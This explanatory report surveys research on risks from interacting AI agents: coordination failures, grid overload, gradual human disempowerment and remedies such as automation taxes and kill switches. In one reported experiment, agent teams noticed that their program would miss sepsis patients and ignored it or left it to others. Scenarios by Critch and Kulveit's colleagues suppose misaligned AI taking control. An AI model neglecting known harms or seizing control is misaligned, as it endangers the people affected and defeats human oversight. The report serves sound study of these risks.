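These results partly reflect divided information rather than a conflict between users. The single agent received everyone's requests directly, while the separate agents had to pass information on. In the clinic, three of the five models did almost as well in groups as alone when each patient gave all the facts in one call. But divided information was not the whole problem. When the facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 groups failed to see some patients in time, and for 80 per cent of those patients, some agent eventually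 had all the facts.

Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each setting. With the computing budget, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent once they had a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first. With the software release, telling the agents which corrections mattered most raised the result to about 97 per cent, if one of them also dropped the least important correction. In the clinic, firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on what other callers said raised success to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5.

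Letting only a lead agent place the shared order hardly helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 trials with this change, 47 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they changed nothing. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 per cent.

Agents may also need a way to avoid all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose which resource to request and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on one of the OpenAI models completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving the whole group the same number lowered it to 5.1. Overall, about three-quarters of requests went to the most popular option with either kind of number, so different numbers helped by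 spreading choices more evenly within each group.

All of this happened in simulations, but the conditions already exist outside them. Programmers' agents work on shared code, and several people's agents can add to one food delivery order. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead agent may not be available when agents from different users meet by chance.

### When nobody on the team checks

Agents in a team can share a goal and still neglect a danger because each treats it as someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The classic studies from the 1960s examined why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency when other people are present.

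In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in five Claude models. In their main test, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

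Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. No program could catch 27 of them and keep to the budget, because catching that many would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, and a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that their program caught.

The experiment compared a single agent that did all the work with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's safety score was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models.

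More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second test, the agents built a news recommender, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. In a third test, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but most of the other models showed smaller gaps. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of the single model or from the team's results on another task.

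To isolate the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts from the sepsis test. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would miss sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often, even though each had nine agents that could have acted. Team agents that did notice the danger were more likely to ignore it, justify it or leave it to a colleague.

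Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. The researchers then calculated how much of this gap remained between single agents and teams that had behaved alike in these respects. It fell to 18 points when they adjusted for testing, to 17 when they also adjusted for noticing the harm, and to 4 when they also adjusted for attempts to fix it. The three behaviours therefore accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

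That calculation probably overstates how well the cause is understood. Its last step nearly measures the result itself, because a team that tries to catch more sepsis cases will usually catch more. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each trial's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news test, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

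Experiments with differently organised teams provide firmer evidence. The table shows the average increase in the sepsis safety score from each change, and how much of that increase the three behaviours explained.

| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all agents | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| A written safety specification | 15 | 6% (not significant) |
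| One agent put in charge of safety | 26 | 76% |
| Both the specification and the safety lead | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead could change any part of the program, and appointing one led agents to test and fix more. The written specification seems instead to have made each programmer more cautious about its own part. Using both was the most reliable remedy in both programming tests, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news test.

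Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap either. Making one agent responsible, and giving it the power to act on that responsibility, worked much better than making all of them responsible.

Developers usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, because an agent that interferes with other work can also cause harm. The programs that scored lower on safety because they missed more patients also had the benefit of costing less. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one because it reflects what an aligned and fully informed decision-maker would do. They tested only Claude models on artificial tasks, so their results do not show how often teams of agents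 in actual use neglect real dangers.

### When home batteries follow the same price

In these experiments, one organisation could appoint a safety lead, but an electricity grid connects millions of devices with different owners, and each may have good reason to respond to the same signal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a report from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a future grid in which AI agents run homes, trade power and balance supply with demand. This is a hypothetical scenario, and the report does not estimate how likely it is or describe any blackout that interacting AI agents have caused.

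One danger in the scenario is that trading agents chase rising electricity prices, as trend followers do with shares. Another is that agents develop their own signals for coordinating the grid. Engineers cannot read these signals, so they may not notice a fault or an attack before it spreads and causes a blackout.

Darius and colleagues also assume that agents in homes will respond to prices by themselves, which could overload a local grid without any trading or secret signals. For example, suppose a neighbourhood of 100 homes has a combined demand that peaks at 169 kilowatts on a winter evening and is 60 kilowatts at night. Fifty of the homes also have a battery that holds 8 kilowatt-hours and charges at 4 kilowatts. If electricity is cheapest at 2 a.m. and every battery starts charging then, demand rises to 260 kilowatts, 54 per cent above the old peak. Spreading the same charging evenly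 over five hours would keep demand at 140 kilowatts. Each agent saves its owner money, but together they may overload the local transformer. Simple timers would have the same effect.

Most studies assume that the price stays the same however many batteries charge. The energy economist Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, argues that this exaggerates the danger. When batteries across a whole country charge in the cheapest hour, they raise the price in that hour, which makes other hours just as attractive. In a simulation based on German data, with batteries in half of all homes, the local peak rose by 83 per cent if prices were fixed but fell by 6 per cent if prices responded to charging. Electric cars are a harder test because they charge faster and hold more energy. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), electric cars raised the peak by 260 per cent with fixed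 prices but by only 5 per cent with responsive ones, after allowing for the extra electricity that driving requires.

The result depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting what their customers' batteries will do. If they don't, many identical batteries may all charge in whichever hour is slightly cheaper. Once retailers expect that, the hour becomes the most expensive one, and the batteries all switch to another. Responsive prices also protect a neighbourhood less if it has far more batteries than the rest of the country, because its charging barely affects the national price.

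Smaller versions of the overload have already appeared outside simulations. Hirth describes a British trial with 708 home battery installations on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. Demand from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent higher than the evening peak had been before the batteries were installed. Of six studies of electric cars based on field trials or meter readings, five found new peaks. Four of those five involved tariffs with cheap hours fixed in advance, so the price could not rise when many drivers charged at once. However, these studies measured stress on local equipment, and none of them tested the wider blackout in the Fraunhofer scenario.

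### A social score that nobody designed

In the second Fraunhofer scenario, which concerns welfare benefits, agents working for public offices and for citizens assess the parties they deal with and share their assessments. Suppose one agent wrongly marks a claimant as unreliable. Other agents treat the mark as evidence, ask for more documents and record the resulting delays as further signs of unreliability. Eventually the claimant has a low standing with every office, although no government decided to rank its citizens and no single office holds the whole record.

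When Darius and colleagues wrote the report in December 2025, they knew of no welfare system that used interacting agents in this way. They base the scenario on simpler government software, such as SyRI in the Netherlands, which they describe as a prime example of institutionalised discrimination by algorithm. Such cases show that automated welfare decisions can treat people unfairly, but governments set up those systems deliberately. No one has yet tested whether separate agents would create a lasting social score by themselves.

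## Could these effects gradually remove people's influence over society?

In theory, people could gradually lose their say over the economy, culture and government through many decisions to use AI that are each sensible on their own, even if no agent sought power. This idea is known as gradual disempowerment. Researchers disagree about whether everyone would lose influence or only people without wealth or public office. Nobody has observed the whole process, so the case for it rests on reasoning and historical comparison.

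### The argument step by step

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by claiming that large institutions serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on people, and so have reason to look after them even when nobody forces them to. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and that we overlook it because every society has had it.

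Their next claim is that AI could supply most of what institutions now need from people.

| | What it needs from people | What AI could supply | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and spending out of wages | Labour, and decisions about what to buy and build | Pay, the power to strike and much of their buying power |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | Stories, news, conversation and companionship | A natural limit on harmful ideas |
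| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and general compliance | Tax revenue from AI firms, surveillance, automated forces and offices | Bargaining power, and officials who can refuse an order |

An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful ideas can become. If AI systems could keep an idea in circulation, the idea would no longer need healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models then took on the same personality with little prompting.

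The argument also depends on competition. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to faster rivals, and a country that does so falls behind other countries. Firms and students also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes replacing people even more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems would not be enough, because each one may be doing exactly what its developer intended.

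People could lose influence without becoming poor. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000, while the part that people direct by their own choices grows from 90 to 180. They are twice as rich, but they direct only 18 per cent of the economy, down from 90 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

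### How one loss could lead to another

Institutions can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but their influence on each other can also do harm. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing staff with AI could likewise lobby for looser rules, replace more staff and then have more money for lobbying.

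Attempts to repair one institution can also put more strain on another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it just as it stops depending on their taxes. Suppose a government gets 85 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's pay and spending, and 15 per cent from taxes on companies. If a tenth of the population stops working and spending in protest, the government loses 8.5 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose that after automation, people provide 20 per cent of revenue and AI companies provide 80 per cent. The same protest would cost the government only 2 per cent, while a company that pays a quarter of the corporate taxes could threaten to leave, which would cost it 20 per cent.

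Similarly, a government with the power to protect citizens from manipulative AI content also has power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would limit that power, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to AI-made media that sways voters.

People could start losing influence before agents work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams win business but their work reflects human values less well, economically important work will drift away from those values even while people still take part in it.

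### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) had told a similar story about companies. Software firms sell AI assistants that make management decisions, and companies that don't use them fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. These companies eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. People receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies go on to use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

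Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the rest have to follow. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose outcome hardly depends on who carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will get there no matter who leads, even if one person wanders off for a while. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so shutting down or fixing one company would achieve little. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as building agents that care about human survival.

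The retellings show that many routes to the same ending are imaginable, which is weaker than showing that real economies tend towards it. The companies in the story are also already misaligned, because training has given them goals that nobody can read. A fully automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could trade just as fast, but it would have a reason to protect the water and air they need. It might still pollute, since most of the damage would fall on others, but governments already regulate such pollution, so the story's ending also depends on that regulation failing.

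Critch nevertheless considers the danger large. Kulveit and colleagues quote his personal estimate, made in 2024, of a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to extinction.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

Davidson (2025) gives a detailed critique in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post labeled as rough notes. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the income goes to the people who own the machines. Competition gives these owners no reason to let an AI keep the profits. Even if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. Davidson expects this to make a small number of owners and officials very powerful, but not to take power away from all humans.

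Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxes work only if the state enforces them, so people would depend even more on the state. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will get by, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits may not if those stop. Another commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians then had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson answered that such limits would favour the few people who can invest, which would again concentrate power.

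*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, also expects people to keep the power to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. But it suggests that the owner of an AI-run company might choose to pay the AI a salary if the company did well. AIs could then acquire their own money with their owners' consent, which weakens Davidson's argument.

Legal control can also outlast real control. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government raises or spends it. Another commenter objected that the British monarchy's history looks more like an open struggle for power than a gradual loss of it. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and the commenter argued that later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others.

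Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Past redistribution is therefore weak evidence that states would redistribute income if they no longer needed those workers and soldiers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that a government can hand out wealth and later withhold it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reviews many possible schemes but assumes that AI does not seize control, because an AI that ignored human property rights would make every scheme irrelevant.

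Culture raises a similar dispute. Davidson thinks that people with money would still shape culture as its customers, and others would copy those who visibly thrive. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what customers want. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with little money already influence some of the richest people in the world.

### Could aligned agents warn people in time?

A truthful AI could tell leaders where events were heading. Davidson points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so changing course would require agreement among a small number of people. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and their AI systems could help them negotiate. A gradual process would also give everyone time to understand the problem and respond.

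Defenders of the argument reply that leaders already often choose bad advisers. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that some might knowingly accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Each person who accepts puts pressure on the others, who must keep up in the short term to have any influence later.

Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side. In that scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling truthful AI because its warnings make them look bad. Eventually even the companies' own staff lose access to truthful AI. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still guessed that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

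Handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily a loss. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could make many of them better than people do, and people still have influence over decisions they can take back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

### Does the argument need misaligned AI after all?

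Davidson finds gradual disempowerment convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few people end up with most of the power. Kulveit replies that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI serves the considered wishes of all humanity, Davidson is right. But if it means only that AI does what its developer wants, the danger remains, because a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution rather than its citizens or even its ministers. Officials would then approve decisions they no longer really made. An AI that served the president personally would avoid this but would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship.

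Davidson asks why the officials would not notice and change the AI's goals, and finds the paper too abstract to answer. The argument is therefore more persuasive that ordinary citizens could lose their influence than that everyone could. Citizens could lose theirs even if every AI system obeyed its owner, but the owners could lose theirs only if the AI were misaligned or they failed to act on what it told them.

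### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats people as onlookers. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and none represents the public recognising a threat and organising against it. People have resisted new technologies before. Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. The shock might also be softer in the European Union, which has stronger worker protections.

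Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that AI could help a state predict unrest and suppress it before it becomes a threat, and that countries that hold back on AI may become weaker than those that don't. Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI and that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. But the objection weakens the claim that the loss would be global, because the outcome would vary if even a few large countries chose differently.

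### The premise that carries most weight

Davidson accepts that AI may replace most human work and that competition encourages this. The argument then depends mainly on whether votes and property rights would remain effective once institutions no longer needed people's labour.

The closest real evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live largely on income from oil or other resources. They depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse", a version of the argument built on this comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses the comparison, and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live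 in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services, though their citizens have little say in politics.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income. This is an imperfect test because the Norwegian state still needs its people to work. Pensioners keep their votes and receive large public payments although they do little paid work, but they are also an imperfect counterexample because they live among workers who expect to retire one day.

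The premise would look weaker if AI earned a large share of a country's income and government policy still followed what ordinary voters wanted, or if owners of companies run mostly by AI could still overrule or replace it in practice. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends unsupervised. These figures would show how much AI had replaced people, but not whether people had lost influence as a result. They also propose measuring how far democratic processes still affect outcomes, which comes closer to testing the premise.

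How well institutions serve people today is also uncertain. The essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that if they do so less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, the rest of their argument needs re-examining, because the means of correcting mistakes may already be weak.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, see one another's answers and can then change their own.

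Inequality and unemployment was one of only five risks to which the experts gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Multi-agent risk must have scored between 5 and 10 per cent, because it was not among those five and all 24 risks scored above 5 per cent. It was also outside the five most severe risks in the scenario without new precautions. Those five included competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states, with a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

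"Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. But $100 billion is only about a third of 1 per cent of annual US output. If Edlich and Slok's estimate that AI already costs American workers $28 billion a year in pay were right, the lost pay would exceed $100 billion within four years. A high rating for inequality and unemployment therefore does not mean that the experts expect people to lose control of society.

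According to the study, its thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm, experts may have had different harms in mind, and the percentages are averages of personal beliefs. Five years is also a short time for the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so even a low rating would be weak evidence about whether it could happen later.

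## What could prevent harms that no single developer or user causes?

Lawsuits are a weak remedy for harm that nobody caused alone, so most proposals try to prevent it. Governments could tax firms for the harm they cause others, require agents' behavior to be less correlated, and test how agents behave in groups. By late 2026, few of these measures were in force, and most of those few had been designed for other dangers.

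### Who pays when every agent worked as designed?

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In the invented bank failure, carelessness would be hard to prove because the customers gave sensible instructions, the assistants followed them, and the developer could show that its tests had found no fault. Causation would also be hard to prove, because courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. The bank could pay only 250 of the 1,000 transfers, so it would still have failed with one fewer.

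Product liability requires a defect, but not carelessness. New EU rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and require courts to consider how it can be expected to interact with other products. A lawyer could argue that a savings assistant is defective if it will predictably start bank runs once thousands of people use it. But the rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as lost savings or lower pay.

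Some of these harms occur without anyone breaking the law. A firm has no legal right to the customers it loses because of another firm's layoffs. American and EU competition law forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but generally allows them to keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices.

Legal scholars have suggested ways around some of these obstacles. Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 for compulsory insurance and for strict liability, under which AI developers would pay for certain harms however careful they had been. *How to Count AIs* proposes that agents act through companies that people own and others can sue. Such companies would help victims find someone to sue, but a court would still have to decide what the company had done wrong.

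Courts have a method for dividing responsibility when nobody can tell whose product caused a harm. In 1980, a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken could not prove which company had made the pills, so California's Supreme Court allowed her to claim damages from the drug's makers in proportion to their market shares. Under a similar rule, a developer that supplied 60 per cent of the savings assistants would pay 60 per cent of the losses from the run, which would give it a strong reason to prevent one. But a developer with a tenth of the market would bear the full cost of making its own agents safer and save only a tenth of the resulting reduction in damages.

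Financial regulators have so far concentrated on simpler cases. In a June speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed liability for erroneous or fraudulent payments by agents as one of the unsettled questions (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). A run in which every payment was correct and authorised would be harder to resolve.

### Six remedies for excess layoffs

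A tax can work without anyone proving fault, but it has to affect the right decision. In the layoff model, a firm stops automating when

s − ℓ/N − kα = 0,

where s is the saving per task, ℓ/N is the firm's own share of the lost sales, and kα is the rising cost of automating further. A policy changes the automation rate only if it changes something in this equation. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas use the rule to compare six remedies.

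The table applies their formulas to the worked example with seven firms, where the wage is 1, s is 0.7, ℓ is 0.35 and k is 1. The best joint rate is the one that maximises the firms' total profit.

| Remedy | Firms automate | Best joint rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Profits tax at any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
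| Retraining that raises recovered pay from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Agreement among six of the seven firms | 40% (members) | 35% | 5 (members) |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A profits tax does not change a firm's choice to automate, because it takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns. With a tax of 25 per cent, automating a task that would have added 0.10 to profit adds 0.075 instead, so the firm still does it. The tax multiplies every term in the equation by 0.75, so the solution stays the same. The government can give the revenue to workers, but this does not change the firm's choice either.

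A basic income pays people the same amount whether or not they have a job. It raises the industry's sales, but by the same amount whatever a firm does, so it doesn't affect the firm's decision about layoffs. It could even widen the gap by attracting new firms with higher profits, because each firm would then bear a smaller share of the sales lost to its layoffs. Falk and Tsoukalas still see a basic income as a useful complement to other policies because it raises living standards.

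Retraining narrows the gap without slowing automation, because displaced workers who find better jobs spend more. In the example, firms automate slightly more, but the best joint rate rises from 35 to 50 per cent because each layoff does less damage. The remedy depends on the demanding assumption that retraining doubles the pay displaced workers recover.

Giving workers shares in their firms returns part of the profit to the industry as spending, but the effect is small because workers spend only half their income there. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate 61 per cent of their tasks. Firms would not offer such shares voluntarily, because a firm gets back only about 7 cents in sales for each dollar of profit it gives up.

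Firms could bargain with their rivals or with their own workers. An agreement among rivals would narrow the gap between the automation rate firms choose and the rate that is best for their owners jointly, but each firm would gain by breaking it. A firm and its workers might instead negotiate severance pay, which makes each layoff more expensive. With severance of 0.2 per automated task, firms would automate 46 per cent of tasks instead of 65. But severance also lowers the jointly best rate to 25 per cent, so a gap of 21 points remains. A firm's workers have no reason to bargain over the sales that other firms lose.

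### How the automation tax works

A tax of τ (tau) on each automated task reduces the firm's saving from s to s − τ. The automation rate becomes (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k, which equals the best joint rate, (s − ℓ)/k, when

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

The charge equals the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the costs they impose on others. In the example, it is 0.35 × 6/7, or 0.30, which doubles the cost of having AI do a task.

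Whether owners benefit from an automation tax depends on what happens to the revenue. Without the tax, each firm earns 0.016 more per task-position than it would with no automation. If the government taxes automation and divides the revenue equally among the firms, the gain rises to 0.061. If the government keeps the revenue, each firm earns 0.044 less than it would with no automation.

The government could instead pay the revenue to displaced workers. They would then spend more, so each layoff would do less harm and the tax could be lower. By the paper's formulas, the right tax falls to 0.21 and firms automate 45.5 per cent of their tasks. Workers' total income is then about 78 per cent of its starting level, compared with 54.5 per cent without the tax. The owners' gain is only 0.008, so they would have reason to oppose this version, although the model's main argument is that restraint benefits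 them too.

Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a mix of payments to displaced workers now and retraining for the longer term. If retraining succeeded, the tax could shrink over time. They also cite a 2022 study by Guerreiro and colleagues in which the best tax on robots eventually falls to zero, as displaced workers retire and younger ones choose occupations knowing what machines can do.

The tax does not have to be exactly the right size. The loss in the firms' joint profit from choosing the wrong automation rate grows with the square of the error, so a tax half the ideal size removes three-quarters of the loss. But a tax twice the ideal size is as bad for joint profit as no tax, even if the firms get the revenue back.

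### The case against taxing automation

The first practical difficulty is deciding what counts as an automated task. A firm that replaces ten clerks with an agent has clearly automated their work. The case is less clear for a new firm that never employed clerks, or for an accountant who uses AI to serve twice as many clients and has automated only parts of a job. A tax on AI use would be easier to collect, but it would also fall on AI that helps people do their work. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that measuring automation is hard, but think an approximate measure is feasible because a tax authority, unlike a rival firm, can demand payroll and purchasing records.

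The ideal tax also depends on how productive AI becomes, because the tax must offset firms' attempts to win one another's customers with more productive AI. In the example with outside spending of 10, AI that produces 10 per cent more than a person would raise the ideal tax from 0.30 to about 0.45. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the ideal policy in the model would be a subsidy instead.

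A tax could also slow growth. The automation it prevents in the basic example would have saved about 0.06 per task-position after integration costs, or 6 per cent of the original wage bill. In the model, that automation also loses the industry 0.105 in sales, which outweighs the saving. But if lower interest rates led other people to spend or invest more, the sales would not be lost and the tax would only make production more expensive. The case for the tax is therefore strongest when a central bank cannot keep demand up.

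Firms might also move abroad. If one country doubled the cost of having AI do a task, foreign firms could still do the task at the old cost and sell the product in that country. A tax on imports could offset that advantage, but officials would have to know how much AI each foreign supplier used. Falk and Tsoukalas do not fully compare such costs, so their finding that only a tax can close the gap does not show that a government should adopt one.

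### Paying firms to employ people

A subsidy for human work can affect a firm's decision in the same way as a tax on automation. If the government paid 0.30 for every task done by a person, the saving from automation would again fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and firms would automate 35 per cent of tasks. Nobody would have to define an automated task, and firms would have less reason to leave than under the tax. But the subsidy would cost the government 0.195 per task-position, whereas the tax would raise 0.105.

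Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies, or equivalent cuts in labour taxes, to help keep people employed in tasks that firms can't automate, without causing high inflation. In their model, machines are so cheap that firms automate every task they can, with or without a subsidy.

Suppose full employment requires the cost of an hour's work to fall from $30 to $28.50. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, so without a subsidy prices would have to rise by about 5 per cent to bring down the real cost. A subsidy of $1.50 an hour would lower the employer's cost immediately while the worker still received $30. It would also support workers' spending, though less if the government paid for it by raising other taxes on workers.

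The subsidy suits an economy where the main problems are lost demand and wages that adjust slowly. If machines could eventually do nearly all work, the subsidy would have to be very large to protect pay, because it would have to cover most of the difference between a living wage and the price of computing.

### How to make agents sell less in step

Remedies for synchronised choices aim to stop many agents from acting at the same moment. In Kohli's simulations, AI wealth advisers deepened several past crashes, and Kohli also tested remedies. The next table shows how the remedies changed tail losses, meaning the worst five-day falls caused by the agents' own trading, when the agents managed 5 per cent of the market.

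| Remedy | Change in tail losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider | No change |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A limit on agents' combined trading | −35% |
| Varied risk settings | −52% |
| Spread trades, the trading limit and varied settings together | −63% |

Varied settings keep agents from all cutting their clients' shares at the same level of volatility or after the same loss. The limit on agents' combined trades takes effect when those trades reach 20 per cent of a normal day's volume, and holds them to 10 per cent. It was active on about 15 per cent of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1 per cent when combined with the other two measures. A much tighter limit, used without the other two measures, cut tail losses by 59 per cent but restricted trading on more than half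 of all days.

The best measure depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying their settings cut tail losses by 65 per cent and spreading out trades cut them by 19 per cent. When every agent sold after a fixed loss, spreading out trades cut tail losses by 34 per cent, but varying the settings had no clear effect. Volatility is a signal that all the agents share, so they need to respond to it differently. Under the fixed-loss rule, clients already reach the limit at different times, and the greater danger is that each sale is large and sudden.

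Using agents from several providers limits the damage from one provider's mistake. This might matter more for agents that shop or give medical advice, where the danger is that many agents share the same opinion.

In Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash, the combined measures reduced the extra fall caused by agents from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. They also cut tail losses by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, at no measurable cost to clients. However, these results all come from versions of the same model, in which other investors hardly react to the agents.

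Advisers may not adopt these measures unless they are required to. If everyone sells slowly, prices fall less and all clients benefit. But an adviser that sells slowly while its rivals sell immediately may leave its clients with the worst prices. Kohli therefore wants supervisors to treat the settings of client-protection rules as a matter of market stability. Every client could still have a risk limit, as long as the limits did not all take effect at the same time.

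Spreading orders over time could also help with bank runs. If the thousand savings assistants each moved their $20,000 in five daily instalments, the bank would pay out $4 million on the first day, less than the $5 million it holds in cash. It would have until the next day to arrange an emergency loan. The delay would not save an insolvent bank, and customers who expected a limit might withdraw before it took effect.

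### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Stock exchanges already stop trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the main index pauses the whole market. In the June speech, Breeden asked whether regulators need a similar safeguard for AI, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question, not a plan. Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the governor, Andrew Bailey, went further in September.

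A circuit breaker gives people time to find out what is happening, without anyone having to prove which agent was at fault. But it acts only after prices have fallen, and it can make a fall worse if traders hurry to sell before the pause. China introduced market-wide breakers at the start of 2016, which stopped trading on two of the first four trading days. The authorities then suspended the breakers.

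At a February meeting recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), experts from banks, technology firms and universities warned that agents might act too quickly for people to use kill switches and circuit breakers as intended. An automatic circuit breaker could act fast enough, but its designers would have to decide in advance which patterns were dangerous.

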